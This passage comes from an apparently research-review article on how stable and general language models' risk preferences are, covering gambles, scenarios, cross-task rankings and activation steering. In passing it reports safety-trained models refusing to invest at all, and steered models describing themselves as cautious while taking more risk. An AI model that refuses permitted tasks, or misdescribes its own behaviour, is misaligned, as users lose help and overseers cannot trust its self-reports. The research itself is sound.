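| Amounts together or apart | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in Mikaelson and colleagues' table, although their text calls it "substantially more stable than the other models on both measures". It has the largest standard deviation, which means its measured preference varies the most, and the largest gap in each of the remaining rows. The text also describes stability as decreasing across OpenAI's model generations, but the falling numbers mean that newer models are more stable.

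Opus 5 is still far from erratic. Its biggest gap, between seeing the amounts together and seeing them one at a time, is about 1.5 tokens on a gamble worth 10 on average. But swapping the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, which sampling noise is unlikely to explain. If the standard deviation of 0.312 describes a single repetition, as the study's method suggests, the average over 50 repetitions has a standard error of about 0.04 tokens.

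The gaps for the structural and semantic versions leave out the most extreme fifth of the results, so the full range for Opus 5 could be wider. They also can't be compared directly with the gap for order, because the highest and lowest of 31 results tend to be further apart than two results are, even if each change has the same typical effect.

### Why 9.49 tokens counts as neutral

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the same gamble to 15 OpenAI models of different sizes, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers treat 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10.

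Because the sure amounts go up in whole tokens, the point where a risk-neutral player's fitted curve crosses 50% depends on how she breaks ties. She gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10, the options are worth the same to her. If she always takes the sure 10, her choices switch between 9 and 10, and the curve crosses 50% at about 9.5. If she always gambles at 10, it crosses at about 10.5, and if she tosses a coin, at about 10.

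A result of 9.49 fits a neutral player who takes the sure amount when the two options are worth the same. It also fits a slightly cautious player who values the gamble at only 9.1 tokens, because both players would make the same eleven choices. The study's 95% interval for a clean switch between 9 and 10 is 9.02 to 9.98, so the test can't distinguish neutrality from a willingness to give up almost a whole token for certainty.

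GPT-4.1's result of 7.57 is low enough to show real caution on this gamble. GPT-4.1 mini's 10.02 is much less clear evidence of the risk-seeking that the study reports, because a risk-neutral player who split her choices at 10 would get about the same result.

The smaller models did not move steadily towards neutrality. The smallest model's result fell from 8.97 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of 9.5 and generally more stable than their predecessors.

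### From ten dollars to ten million

A model whose preference is stable on a 20-token gamble may still treat larger gambles differently. Mikaelson and colleagues tested six models on dollar gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value.

GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. This discount rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, which would have taken about $7.6 million for certain over a gamble worth $10 million on average. The prompt stated the expected value each time, so the discounts weren't just calculation errors.

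Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every payoff size. For Llama, this may be an artefact of the prompt, which printed the expected value and so may have turned the choice into a comparison of two numbers. In another part of the study, Llama valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $123, below its expected value of $200. However, that gamble had more spread than the ones in the payoff-size test, which may also explain the difference.

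### Choosing for a person, or for another AI

One way to test for role play is to change who receives the tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues had nine models choose for themselves, for a human and for another language model. The table shows the certainty equivalents, in tokens, for the five models that distinguished between recipients and, for comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
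|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person. In that condition the model had to estimate what the person would want, and people tend to avoid risk in such experiments, so the lower figures may be reasonable predictions about people. They don't measure the model's own attitude to risk. Even the "for itself" figures could come from the model playing a character, because the base prompt places it in a game and has it judge what is better for itself.

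The team also attached consequences to the tokens. In some prompts, the tokens determined how many extra processor cores the recipient would get, or how strongly its future replies would be steered towards helpful behaviour. For a human recipient, each token was worth $10. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence. Of the 42 comparisons that met the study's quality checks, 20 showed a statistically reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure amount. When Opus 5 was choosing for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 tokens with processor cores at stake and by 1.06 with steering at stake. GPT-5.6 Sol did not change at all.

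These consequences existed only in the prompt, and the team did not try to convince the models otherwise. The results therefore measure how models respond to descriptions of higher stakes. A model might respond differently if its choices actually determined how many processors it got.

### Teachers' pensions and an AI's independence

Realistic stories produced the largest departures from risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 scenarios in which the risky option had two equally likely outcomes. The scenarios included choices about medical treatments, crops and an AI system's access to tools.

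A story also changes the numbers in the gamble, and that alone could alter the choice. To allow for this, the team first gave each model 16 plain dollar gambles that varied in size and spread, then used the answers to predict the model's certainty equivalent for a plain gamble with the same numbers as each story. The effect of the story is the difference between this prediction and the model's actual answer.

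Sonnet 5 showed no reliable effect in any scenario. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each showed a reliable effect in the same scenario, in which the model manages public school teachers' pensions. The risky fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, an average of 7%. In one reply, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a guaranteed 5.5% instead, because a decade at 2% could endanger the teachers' retirement.

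In the pension scenario, the neutral choice could be to switch at either 7% or 8%. Averaging the annual returns of 12% and 2% gives 7%. But someone who is neutral about final wealth should switch at about 8%, because $1 grows over ten years to $3.11 at 12% and $1.22 at 2%, and a certain return would have to be about 8% a year to match the average of $2.16. In a separate analysis of replies, mostly from this scenario, the team found 82 that used this more specialised kind of calculation. Its first check had marked them as errors.

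Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios. The largest effect came in a scenario about how many decisions an AI system may make without human review. In one reply, Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 decisions in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. It explained that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If that explanation is accurate, the choice is weak evidence of Opus 5's attitude to risk, because it had no reason to gamble for more independence.

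Models from 2025 also changed their choices with the context. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions about risk, each in ten paraphrases, and compared the answers with the models' choices in specific scenarios. Across six questions, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 47 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scenarios changed details such as probabilities and roles as well as wording, so some of these differences may have been sensible.

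### When the order decides whether the model answers

The order of the options can affect refusals as well as choices. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because so many of its calls ended in refusals. In the scenario about independent decisions, the refusal rate was 89% when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. A safety filter returned the refusals without giving a reason, so they may not reflect any judgement by the model about the gamble.

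Dropping the refusals would leave the two orders unbalanced. If 100 calls used each order, about 11 usable answers would remain with the gamble first and 99 with the sure option first. About 90% of the data would then come from one order, and any tendency to choose an option because of its position would distort the result. Researchers should report refusals separately for each order before calculating a preference from the remaining answers.

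### Nineteen versions of the treasure-chest game

Li and colleagues ran the best check of this kind on a delayed-loss task. They gave GPT-4o 19 variants of the task, and in all of them it still preferred the good decks to the bad ones, and deck D to deck C. Two variants changed the temperature, four changed the scores, and two set the game in economics or medicine. The other 11 asked GPT-4o to play a character, such as a child or a member of a particular ethnic group.

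This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's result did not come from one choice of wording. But each variant had only ten runs, and Li and colleagues judged the patterns to be "qualitatively unchanged" without measuring how much they varied. A fairly large change could therefore go unnoticed. If a model favoured deck D in eight of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 44% to 97%.

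Only GPT-4o played the variants, so they don't show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still favour deck D in a medical version, or whether o4-mini would still favour deck C. Context did affect GPT-4o's choices in the Cambridge Gambling Task, where it reliably picked the more common type of box except in the economic and medical versions.

Some of the variants should have changed the choices of a player with real preferences. Adding 200 points to every round reduces the number of rounds that end in a loss, which matters to anyone who dislikes losing. An instruction to play as a risk-taker should change the choices of a model that can act out a risk preference. If the choices stay the same under these changes too, the game may be a poor measure of risk preference. A good set of variants would therefore include some changes that should affect the result, so that researchers can check that the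 test can detect them.

### Why 48 runs are not 48 participants

Zhang and colleagues compared 48 simulated players in each condition of their Iowa study with groups of students. The students differ in memory and attitudes to loss, so their average gives some idea of how other students would play. Repeated runs of one prompt are samples from the same model, so they show how that model responds to that prompt, and adding more runs wouldn't show what would happen with another model or wording.

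Results also vary less across runs of a model than across people. In the fits by Li and colleagues, loss aversion has a standard deviation of 1.15 across 120 students and 0.0015 across 120 runs of DeepSeek-R1, although the fitting method probably exaggerates how similar the runs are. Such a small spread can make a difference look larger when it is measured in standard deviations. The reported gap in outcome sensitivity between GPT-4o and the students is 7.3 standard deviations when the variances of the two groups are averaged, and 5.2 when only the students' spread is used. The second figure is still very large, but the first is larger only because GPT-4o's runs are so similar to one another.

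Researchers who want to compare models need to know how reliably their test separates them. If every model receives the same set of wordings, with the same number of runs for each, the reliability is:

reliability = model variance ÷ (model variance + model-by-wording variance ÷ number of wordings + residual variance ÷ total runs per model)

*Model variance* is how much the models' underlying averages differ. *Model-by-wording variance* is how much particular wordings raise or lower particular models' scores relative to the others'. *Residual variance* is how much a model's score varies when it gets the same wording again. A reliability of 1 means all the differences in measured scores come from real differences between models, and 0 means none of them do.

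Suppose these variances are 4, 6 and 10, and the researcher can afford 50 runs of each model. With one wording, the reliability is:

4 ÷ (4 + 6/1 + 10/50) = 0.39

With ten wordings and five runs of each, it is:

4 ÷ (4 + 6/10 + 10/50) = 0.83

Both designs use the same number of runs, but the second is much more reliable because the effects of individual wordings partly cancel out. With only one wording, reliability could not exceed 0.40, however many runs were added. With fifty wordings and one run each, it would be 0.93.

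With the same variances, 48 runs of one wording give a slightly less precise estimate than three runs that each use a different wording. A single run has an error variance of 16, of which 6 comes from the wording and 10 from noise. Averaging 48 runs of one wording reduces only the noise, so the error variance is still about 6.2. Averaging three runs with different wordings reduces both parts, which brings it to about 5.3.

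The formula describes how well a test ranks models, so it does not capture wording effects that shift all models equally. Those effects would still matter for a claim that a model is risk-averse in absolute terms. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 are each almost perfectly stable on the token gamble, but if they all switch at about the same point, the test has little difference between them to measure.

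### What would a very simple player do?

Another check is to put simulated players that follow known rules through the same game, scoring and analysis as the model. If a simple rule produces the same result as the model, the result isn't evidence that the model is doing anything more complicated. Three rules are especially useful for the Iowa game: choosing at random, repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, and maximising expected value.

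Over 100 draws, about 95% of random players get a net score between −0.2 and +0.2, so a score of 0.17 in a single game is weak evidence of learning. An average of 0.17 over many games would be much stronger evidence.

The *win-stay, lose-shift* player keeps drawing from a deck until it loses, then moves to one of the other three at random. It uses only the last result and never learns the average of any deck. But it can still do well in versions of the task where deck C's penalty is always $50, because the penalty then only cancels the reward. If the player counts only a net loss as losing, it never leaves deck C once it gets there. With the cards shuffled, it takes 16 or 17 draws on average to reach C, and its average net score over 100 draws is about 0.82. In the schedule where deck C's penalty can be $25, $50 or $75, a $75 penalty would make the player leave, so its score would be lower.

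If the same player counts any penalty as a loss, it leaves C as readily as it leaves A, and its average score falls to 0. The definition of a loss therefore has to be stated. The player's rule might also explain why o4-mini took 80% of its late draws from deck C. Li and colleagues used new payoffs, so the rule may work differently in their game, but a simulation with those payoffs would test this explanation.

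An expected-value maximiser that already knows the decks chooses only C and D and scores 1. This is the best possible score, but it is not a fair standard for an agent that still has to learn the decks. The two computer strategies that Li and colleagues used are fairer comparisons, but they did not include a random player or a win-stay, lose-shift player. Researchers can also fit their learning equations to the simulated players. If the fitted equations show strong loss aversion in a player that only follows the last result, the same estimate for a language model is not enough to show that the model is loss-averse.

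Simulated players are just as useful for the token gamble. A random player takes the sure amount half the time whether it is 5 tokens or 15, so its fitted curve is almost flat and could cross 50% almost anywhere. If it crosses near 10, the player looks risk-neutral. A player that always picks the first option gives the same flat curve when the two option orders are combined, but looking at each order separately reveals its habit. In their comparison across tasks, Mikaelson and colleagues exclude results with obvious mistakes, such as gambling at the highest sure amount, which removes many players of both kinds.

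### Is perfect stability a preference or a calculation?

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. This calculation gives the same answer whether the choice is presented in a table, in legal language or in the voice of a film-noir narrator. Early GPT models provide some support for this explanation. They were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the comparison easier.

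Newer models seem to have become neutral by changing how they use the expected value, not by getting better at calculating it. The team compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and used other language models to classify the written replies, including 13,538 in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. In those replies, most of the older models usually worked out the expected value. They rarely made mistakes in the sum and more often let the story outweigh the result. Among GPT replies that followed expected value, the share that did not engage with the story at all rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. However, a written explanation may not give the real cause of a choice.

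Models can also make stable choices without calculating expected values. When a bad outcome had an explicit consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models avoided the gamble, and rewording the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 1 to 6% of the distance between the gamble's worst and best outcomes. When the prompt described a bad outcome only as a lower number, cautious choices were much less stable, with shifts of 15 to 24%. The team tentatively suggests that a model is stable when the scenario lets it settle on one rule, such as maximising the average or avoiding a disaster.

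A rule that a model always follows could still count as a preference. Someone who never bets more than $20 has a stable attitude to betting, even if she doesn't think about it each time. But a preference should also help predict choices outside the original test. GPT-5.6 Sol's neutrality on the token gamble did not predict its caution with $10 million or with teachers' pensions.

Choices between options with the same expected value would be more informative, because expected value then gives no reason to prefer either. The token gamble has one such choice, at 10 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear to consistently take the sure amount there, which could be a mild dislike of spread in the outcomes or a way of breaking ties. A researcher could find out which by lowering the sure amount to 9.99 tokens, then 9.9, then 9.5. A model that switches to the gamble at 9.99 was only breaking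 a tie. A model that still takes the sure amount at 9.5, in either order and under many wordings, is giving up half a token on average to avoid the spread, which arithmetic alone can't explain.

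## Does risk-taking in one task predict another task, or the model's own account?

People's risk-taking in one task only weakly predicts their risk-taking in another, and their questionnaire answers predict it even less well. The evidence on language models is mixed. Five of six models from different companies ranked in the same order of caution on all three tasks. But in experiments on small models, changes that made a model take more risk in one task barely affected its choices in another, and changes to how a model described itself did not reliably affect its choices.

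### How well do risk measures agree in people?

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025), Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues combined long-running surveys covering 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. They sorted the measures into three types and estimated how reliable each type is, meaning how much of the difference between people's scores is not due to random error. They also estimated how closely scores on different measures agree.

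| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation with others of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness | "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Pumping a balloon or choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17. For pairs of different types of measure, it was about 0.1 or less, so people who call themselves risk-takers are barely more likely than others to gamble in a task.

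Random error explains some of this. Two noisy measures can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing. The highest correlation they can be expected to show is roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

two tasks: √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0.25

a task and a willingness questionnaire: √(0.25 × 0.61) = 0.39

By this rough calculation, the correlation of 0.20 between tasks is close to the maximum that measurement noise allows, so the tasks may have more in common than that figure suggests. The correlation between tasks and questionnaires is far below its maximum. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem even for tasks, because reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Their behavioural tasks also dealt mostly with money, so the 0.20 doesn't show how well a gamble would predict, say, a medical decision.

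A correlation of about 0.2 between two risk tasks in language models would be similar to the correlation in people. Researchers can run each model a hundred times and average away much of the random error, which is rarely practical with a person. If a model's risk-taking still differs between tasks after averaging, random error is a less likely explanation.

### Drones, patients and portfolios

A model that sends a patient to the front of the queue may be cautious, or it may just think the patient is very ill. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations by asking for a danger rating from 0 to 100 as well as a decision. They gave three tasks to six models and 100 people:

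| Task | What the player rates | What the player does | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone across a grid in hidden wind | Danger of the whole flight, afterwards | Moves up, down, left or right | More moves up or down, fewer forward |
| Assess a simulated patient | The patient's risk at the time of the decision | Assigns one of five levels of urgency | A more urgent level |
| Invest in three assets after seeing 60 past prices for each | Current market risk | Divides the money between them | Less in the most volatile asset |

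The team sorted the decisions in each task into five levels, from most cautious (1) to boldest (5). For each player, they fitted a curve that gives the expected level at every danger rating, then averaged it over all ratings from 0 to 100 to get a score. A model whose expected level falls in a straight line from 5 at no danger to 1 at maximum danger scores 3. A more cautious model, whose line falls from 4 to 1, scores 2.5. The steepness of the curve separately measures how strongly a player reacts to danger, and the models' ranking on this measure changed from task to task.

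The order on the main score was much steadier, and it was identical in the patient and investment tasks:

| Task | Most cautious | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Boldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
| Patient and investment | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Max | GPT-5.2 |

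The five models other than Grok 4 rank in the same order in all three tasks, which Sun and colleagues report as perfect agreement (p = 0.017). With all six models, the patient and investment rankings are still identical, but the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others is only 0.33 (not significant, p = 0.47). Applying Sun and colleagues' test of overall agreement to all six models gives 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p ≈ 0.10).

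Dropping a model after seeing its results usually makes a significance test unreliable, but the agreement among the other five is still very unlikely to be luck. If all three orders were random, the chance that removing one of the six models would leave the rest in identical order would be less than 1 in 2,000. The bigger problem is that Grok 4 is a real counterexample. It was the most cautious of the six with patients and money but the boldest at flying a drone, so its caution in the first two tasks would mislead someone choosing a pilot.

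Six models are also too few to show how common such reversals are. If five out of six models keep their place, the true share of similar models that do so could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The two correlations of 0.33 don't show that the tasks are unrelated either, because with six models, a correlation between two tasks is significant only if at most one pair of models changes order.

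### The same decisions, with different danger ratings

The agreement among the five models could come from how they use the rating scale. Suppose two models always assign the same urgency level to a given patient, but one rates the danger 20 points lower. When both give a rating of 50, the low-rating model has a sicker patient than the other, so it assigns a more urgent level. Sun and colleagues would score it as more cautious, although the two models make the same decision for every patient. If it also gave lower ratings to flights and markets, it would look more cautious in all three tasks.

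Comparing the models' decisions on the same patients would help test this explanation, and the team has released the data from each trial. But decisions alone would bring back the original problem of distinguishing caution from a belief that the patient is very ill. The method can separate the two only if a rating of 50 means much the same thing across models.

The drone task also has problems. The study counts moving up or down as a cautious correction, but the wind pushes the drone along its row, towards the goal or away from it, so these moves don't undo the drift. They mainly help the drone get round walls. Players also rate the danger after the flight, when they can see how often they crashed, so a reckless pilot may rate the same course as more dangerous than a cautious one would. Grok 4's reversal may partly reflect how it navigates. Its decisions at similar danger ratings were also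 the least consistent of the six models' in both the drone and patient tasks, which makes its ranks less certain.

The study found that the models had a narrower range of risk attitudes than the 100 people, and suggests that alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend, has pushed them towards a typical human attitude. But we would also expect six randomly chosen people to span only about half the range of a hundred. A fair comparison would need a measure of spread that doesn't grow with the number of players. It would also help to know how well the 100 people's ranks agreed across the three tasks, which the study doesn't report.

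### Fifty models, five ways of asking

A larger sample gives a better idea of how models differ. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models in five ways, asking each question 100 times:

- The model says whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving.
- It rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.
- It decides how much of $10 to bet, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much.
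- It picks one of six gambles, ranging from a sure $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70.
- It divides $100 between a stock market fund and government bonds.

Some models bet everything and others bet nothing, even within the same family. Their ranking was fairly stable when the researchers multiplied the amounts by 10 or 100, with correlations between the original and new ranks of about 0.67 to 0.97, depending on the task. This is good evidence that the differences between models are more than noise, but asking the same question with larger amounts is a much easier test than switching to another task.

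Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a model's description of itself in the first question predicted its answers to the other four, and they conclude that the models' choices were consistent across tasks. However, the answers to each task could be related to the self-descriptions without being closely related to one another. The second answer is also a self-description, so only three of the four comparisons involve choices, and all three are about money.

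Some of the choices are also ambiguous. In the $10 bet, a model that takes "win two and a half times the amount you bet" as profit will calculate an average gain of 15.5 cents per dollar:

0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155

If it takes the same words to mean the total payout, including its stake, the bet loses 17.5 cents per dollar:

0.33 × 2.5 − 1 = −0.175

A risk-neutral model would bet all $10 under the first reading and nothing under the second. The six gambles are easier to interpret because the two riskiest have the same expected value of $36 and differ only in spread. A model that regularly picks the riskier of those two seems to seek risk, unless it picks that gamble because it is last on the list.

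The researchers used the versions of the open models available in January 2025, many of them small, and asked them to answer without reasoning. Models that work out expected values before answering may now look more alike.

### Does training for good behaviour make models cautious?

Ouyang and colleagues also trained five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on up to 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as a refusal to explain how to make a bomb. They then repeated the risk questions. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2 to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The models stayed more cautious even when prompted to love risk, and some refused to invest at all.

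A small amount of training aimed at good behaviour changed how models handled money, which is the best evidence here for a general disposition. But the training may have affected something broader than risk preference, because a model that has learned to turn down dangerous requests might also turn down a bet, whatever the odds.

Another result from the study suggests that the models' beliefs changed too. The researchers asked both trained and untrained models to read company earnings calls and forecast how much each firm would invest. Light or moderate training sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavily trained models systematically underestimated the firms' plans. The models had no money of their own at stake in the forecasts, so a dislike of gambling doesn't obviously explain the low numbers. The heavily trained models may have become more pessimistic, or more inclined to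 give low figures, and either change could also make them invest less.

### Steering a model from the inside

*Activation steering* can directly test whether the same thing inside a model produces its choices in different tasks, which comparing models can't show. As a model reads text, each layer of its network represents every token as a list of numbers. Researchers average these numbers in each of two contrasting situations, such as prompts that describe a thrill-seeker and prompts that describe a cautious person, and subtract one average from the other. They can then add the resulting list of numbers, called a *direction*, to the model's activity while it does another task. If the direction represents a general taste for risk, adding it should change both the model's questionnaire answers and its choices.

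Kocielnik and colleagues built directions from four kinds of material and tested them on the Columbia Card Task, the balloon task and two questionnaires. One questionnaire covers broad personality with no mention of risk. In the other, respondents say how likely they are to do 30 risky things. The table shows the typical effect of each kind of direction relative to the variation produced by random directions. Effects above about 3.5 are too large to attribute to a random direction.

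| What the direction came from | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions built from the two kinds of description changed answers in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but had no clear effect on choices in any of 40 task tests. Each test combined one method, one model and one task or questionnaire. Making the push up to eight times stronger had a few effects on choices, some towards caution, but the average effect stayed within the range produced by random directions.

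Directions built from the model's own choices, by contrast, changed choices in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. Task instructions seemed to affect both choices and questionnaire answers, but much of their effect on choices came from cues about quantity, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible. When the team removed these and other superficial cues from the directions, only 32% of the effect on choices remained.

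Prompts affect models much more strongly than steering directions do, so the team also gave models the same texts as ordinary instructions. Descriptions of a person, such as a thrill-seeker, still mainly changed how models described themselves on the questionnaires, with choices accounting for about 15% of the combined effect. Task instructions affected questionnaire answers and choices about equally.

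### Why only 7% carried over to the other task

The directions built from a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect when the team applied them to the other task, with a 95% interval from 3 to 13%. One direction built from balloon choices had a typical effect large enough to raise the chance of a high number of pumps from 31% to 69%. On the card task, the same direction would raise the chance of turning more than half the cards from only 49.6% to 50.4%. (Both examples assume a model that starts out evenly split.)

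If the directions just made models give bigger numbers, they should have worked on both tasks, because a bigger number means more risk in each. The result rules that out, but it doesn't prove that each task has its own risk preference. The team built the card-task direction by comparing games in which the model would turn many cards with games in which it would turn few. The first group probably had better odds, so the direction may make a game look safer without making the model more willing to take risks.

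Sun and colleagues asked for danger ratings to separate these two possibilities, and such ratings could help here too. If a direction made the model turn more cards and also lowered its estimate of the danger, at least part of the effect would come from its beliefs about the game. There is no reason to expect a belief about the card game to change how the model plays the balloon game. The balloon prompt also doesn't state the odds, so a model with the same attitude to risk in both games could still play them very differently.

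### Can you ask a model how much risk it takes?

The steering results suggest that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for a set of gambling tasks, though it would be easier to run. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a direction that affects choices with one that affects questionnaire answers, and could shift both towards risk or both towards caution. When they reversed the questionnaire direction, choices and answers diverged in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In some of these cases the model described itself as more cautious while taking more risk. This shows that nothing in these models reliably keeps their answers consistent with their choices. It doesn't show that ordinary models often misdescribe themselves, because the steering required access to the models' internal activity.

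This is compatible with the 50-model study, which found that models' self-descriptions correlated with their choices. Models that developers have trained to be careful may both describe themselves as careful and bet less. A questionnaire would then be somewhat useful for comparing models, even if changing one model's answers did not change its choices. It would be much less useful for checking whether an update had made a particular model safer, because the update might have changed only how the model describes itself.

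Training can bring a model's account of its risk-taking closer to its behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The lottery training by Wang, Li and Chen had a similar effect, which was strongest on financial questions.

### One disposition or many habits?

If each model has a general disposition towards risk, its caution in one task should predict its caution in others, but if it has separate habits, its behaviour with patients reveals little about how it will invest. The stable order of five models in the study by Sun and colleagues seems to support a general disposition, while the 7% carry-over seems to support separate habits. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first comes from comparing different models and the second from changing something inside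 a single model.

Both findings could be true, because a company's training could make its model cautious in several tasks without giving it a single internal setting for caution. Similarly, a school with good coaches can produce pupils who are better than average at both swimming and running, although extra swimming lessons won't make them run faster. Training can adjust many behaviors together, while steering adds one direction at a time, which would also explain how 178 training examples could change answers to several risk questions at once.

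Sun and colleagues suggest that the stable order arises because each model has a general disposition that governs how it responds to danger. Their data don't require this explanation, and the steering results count against it, at least in small models. If a single disposition governed both the card and balloon tasks, it should have been easy to find from the model's choices in either one, unless the method mainly picked up beliefs about the odds.

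Other comparisons also suggest that models have separate habits for each task rather than one general attitude to risk. Of the five models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest fitted loss aversion in the Iowa game, yet they made by far the largest bets in the Cambridge task. A general dislike of losses would predict small bets. Trying to maximise points would explain both results better. GPT-5.6 Sol's attitude to risk also varied by task, as it was neutral on small token gambles but cautious with teachers' pensions.

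The evidence fits separate habits, with some shared influence from training, better than one general disposition. This judgement is tentative because the evidence from inside models covers only four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, making single decisions in two simple games. Larger models may have a more general representation of risk. They may also behave consistently just because they calculate expected value whenever a task gives them the numbers. That consistency wouldn't help predict how they would treat a patient or control a drone without those numbers.
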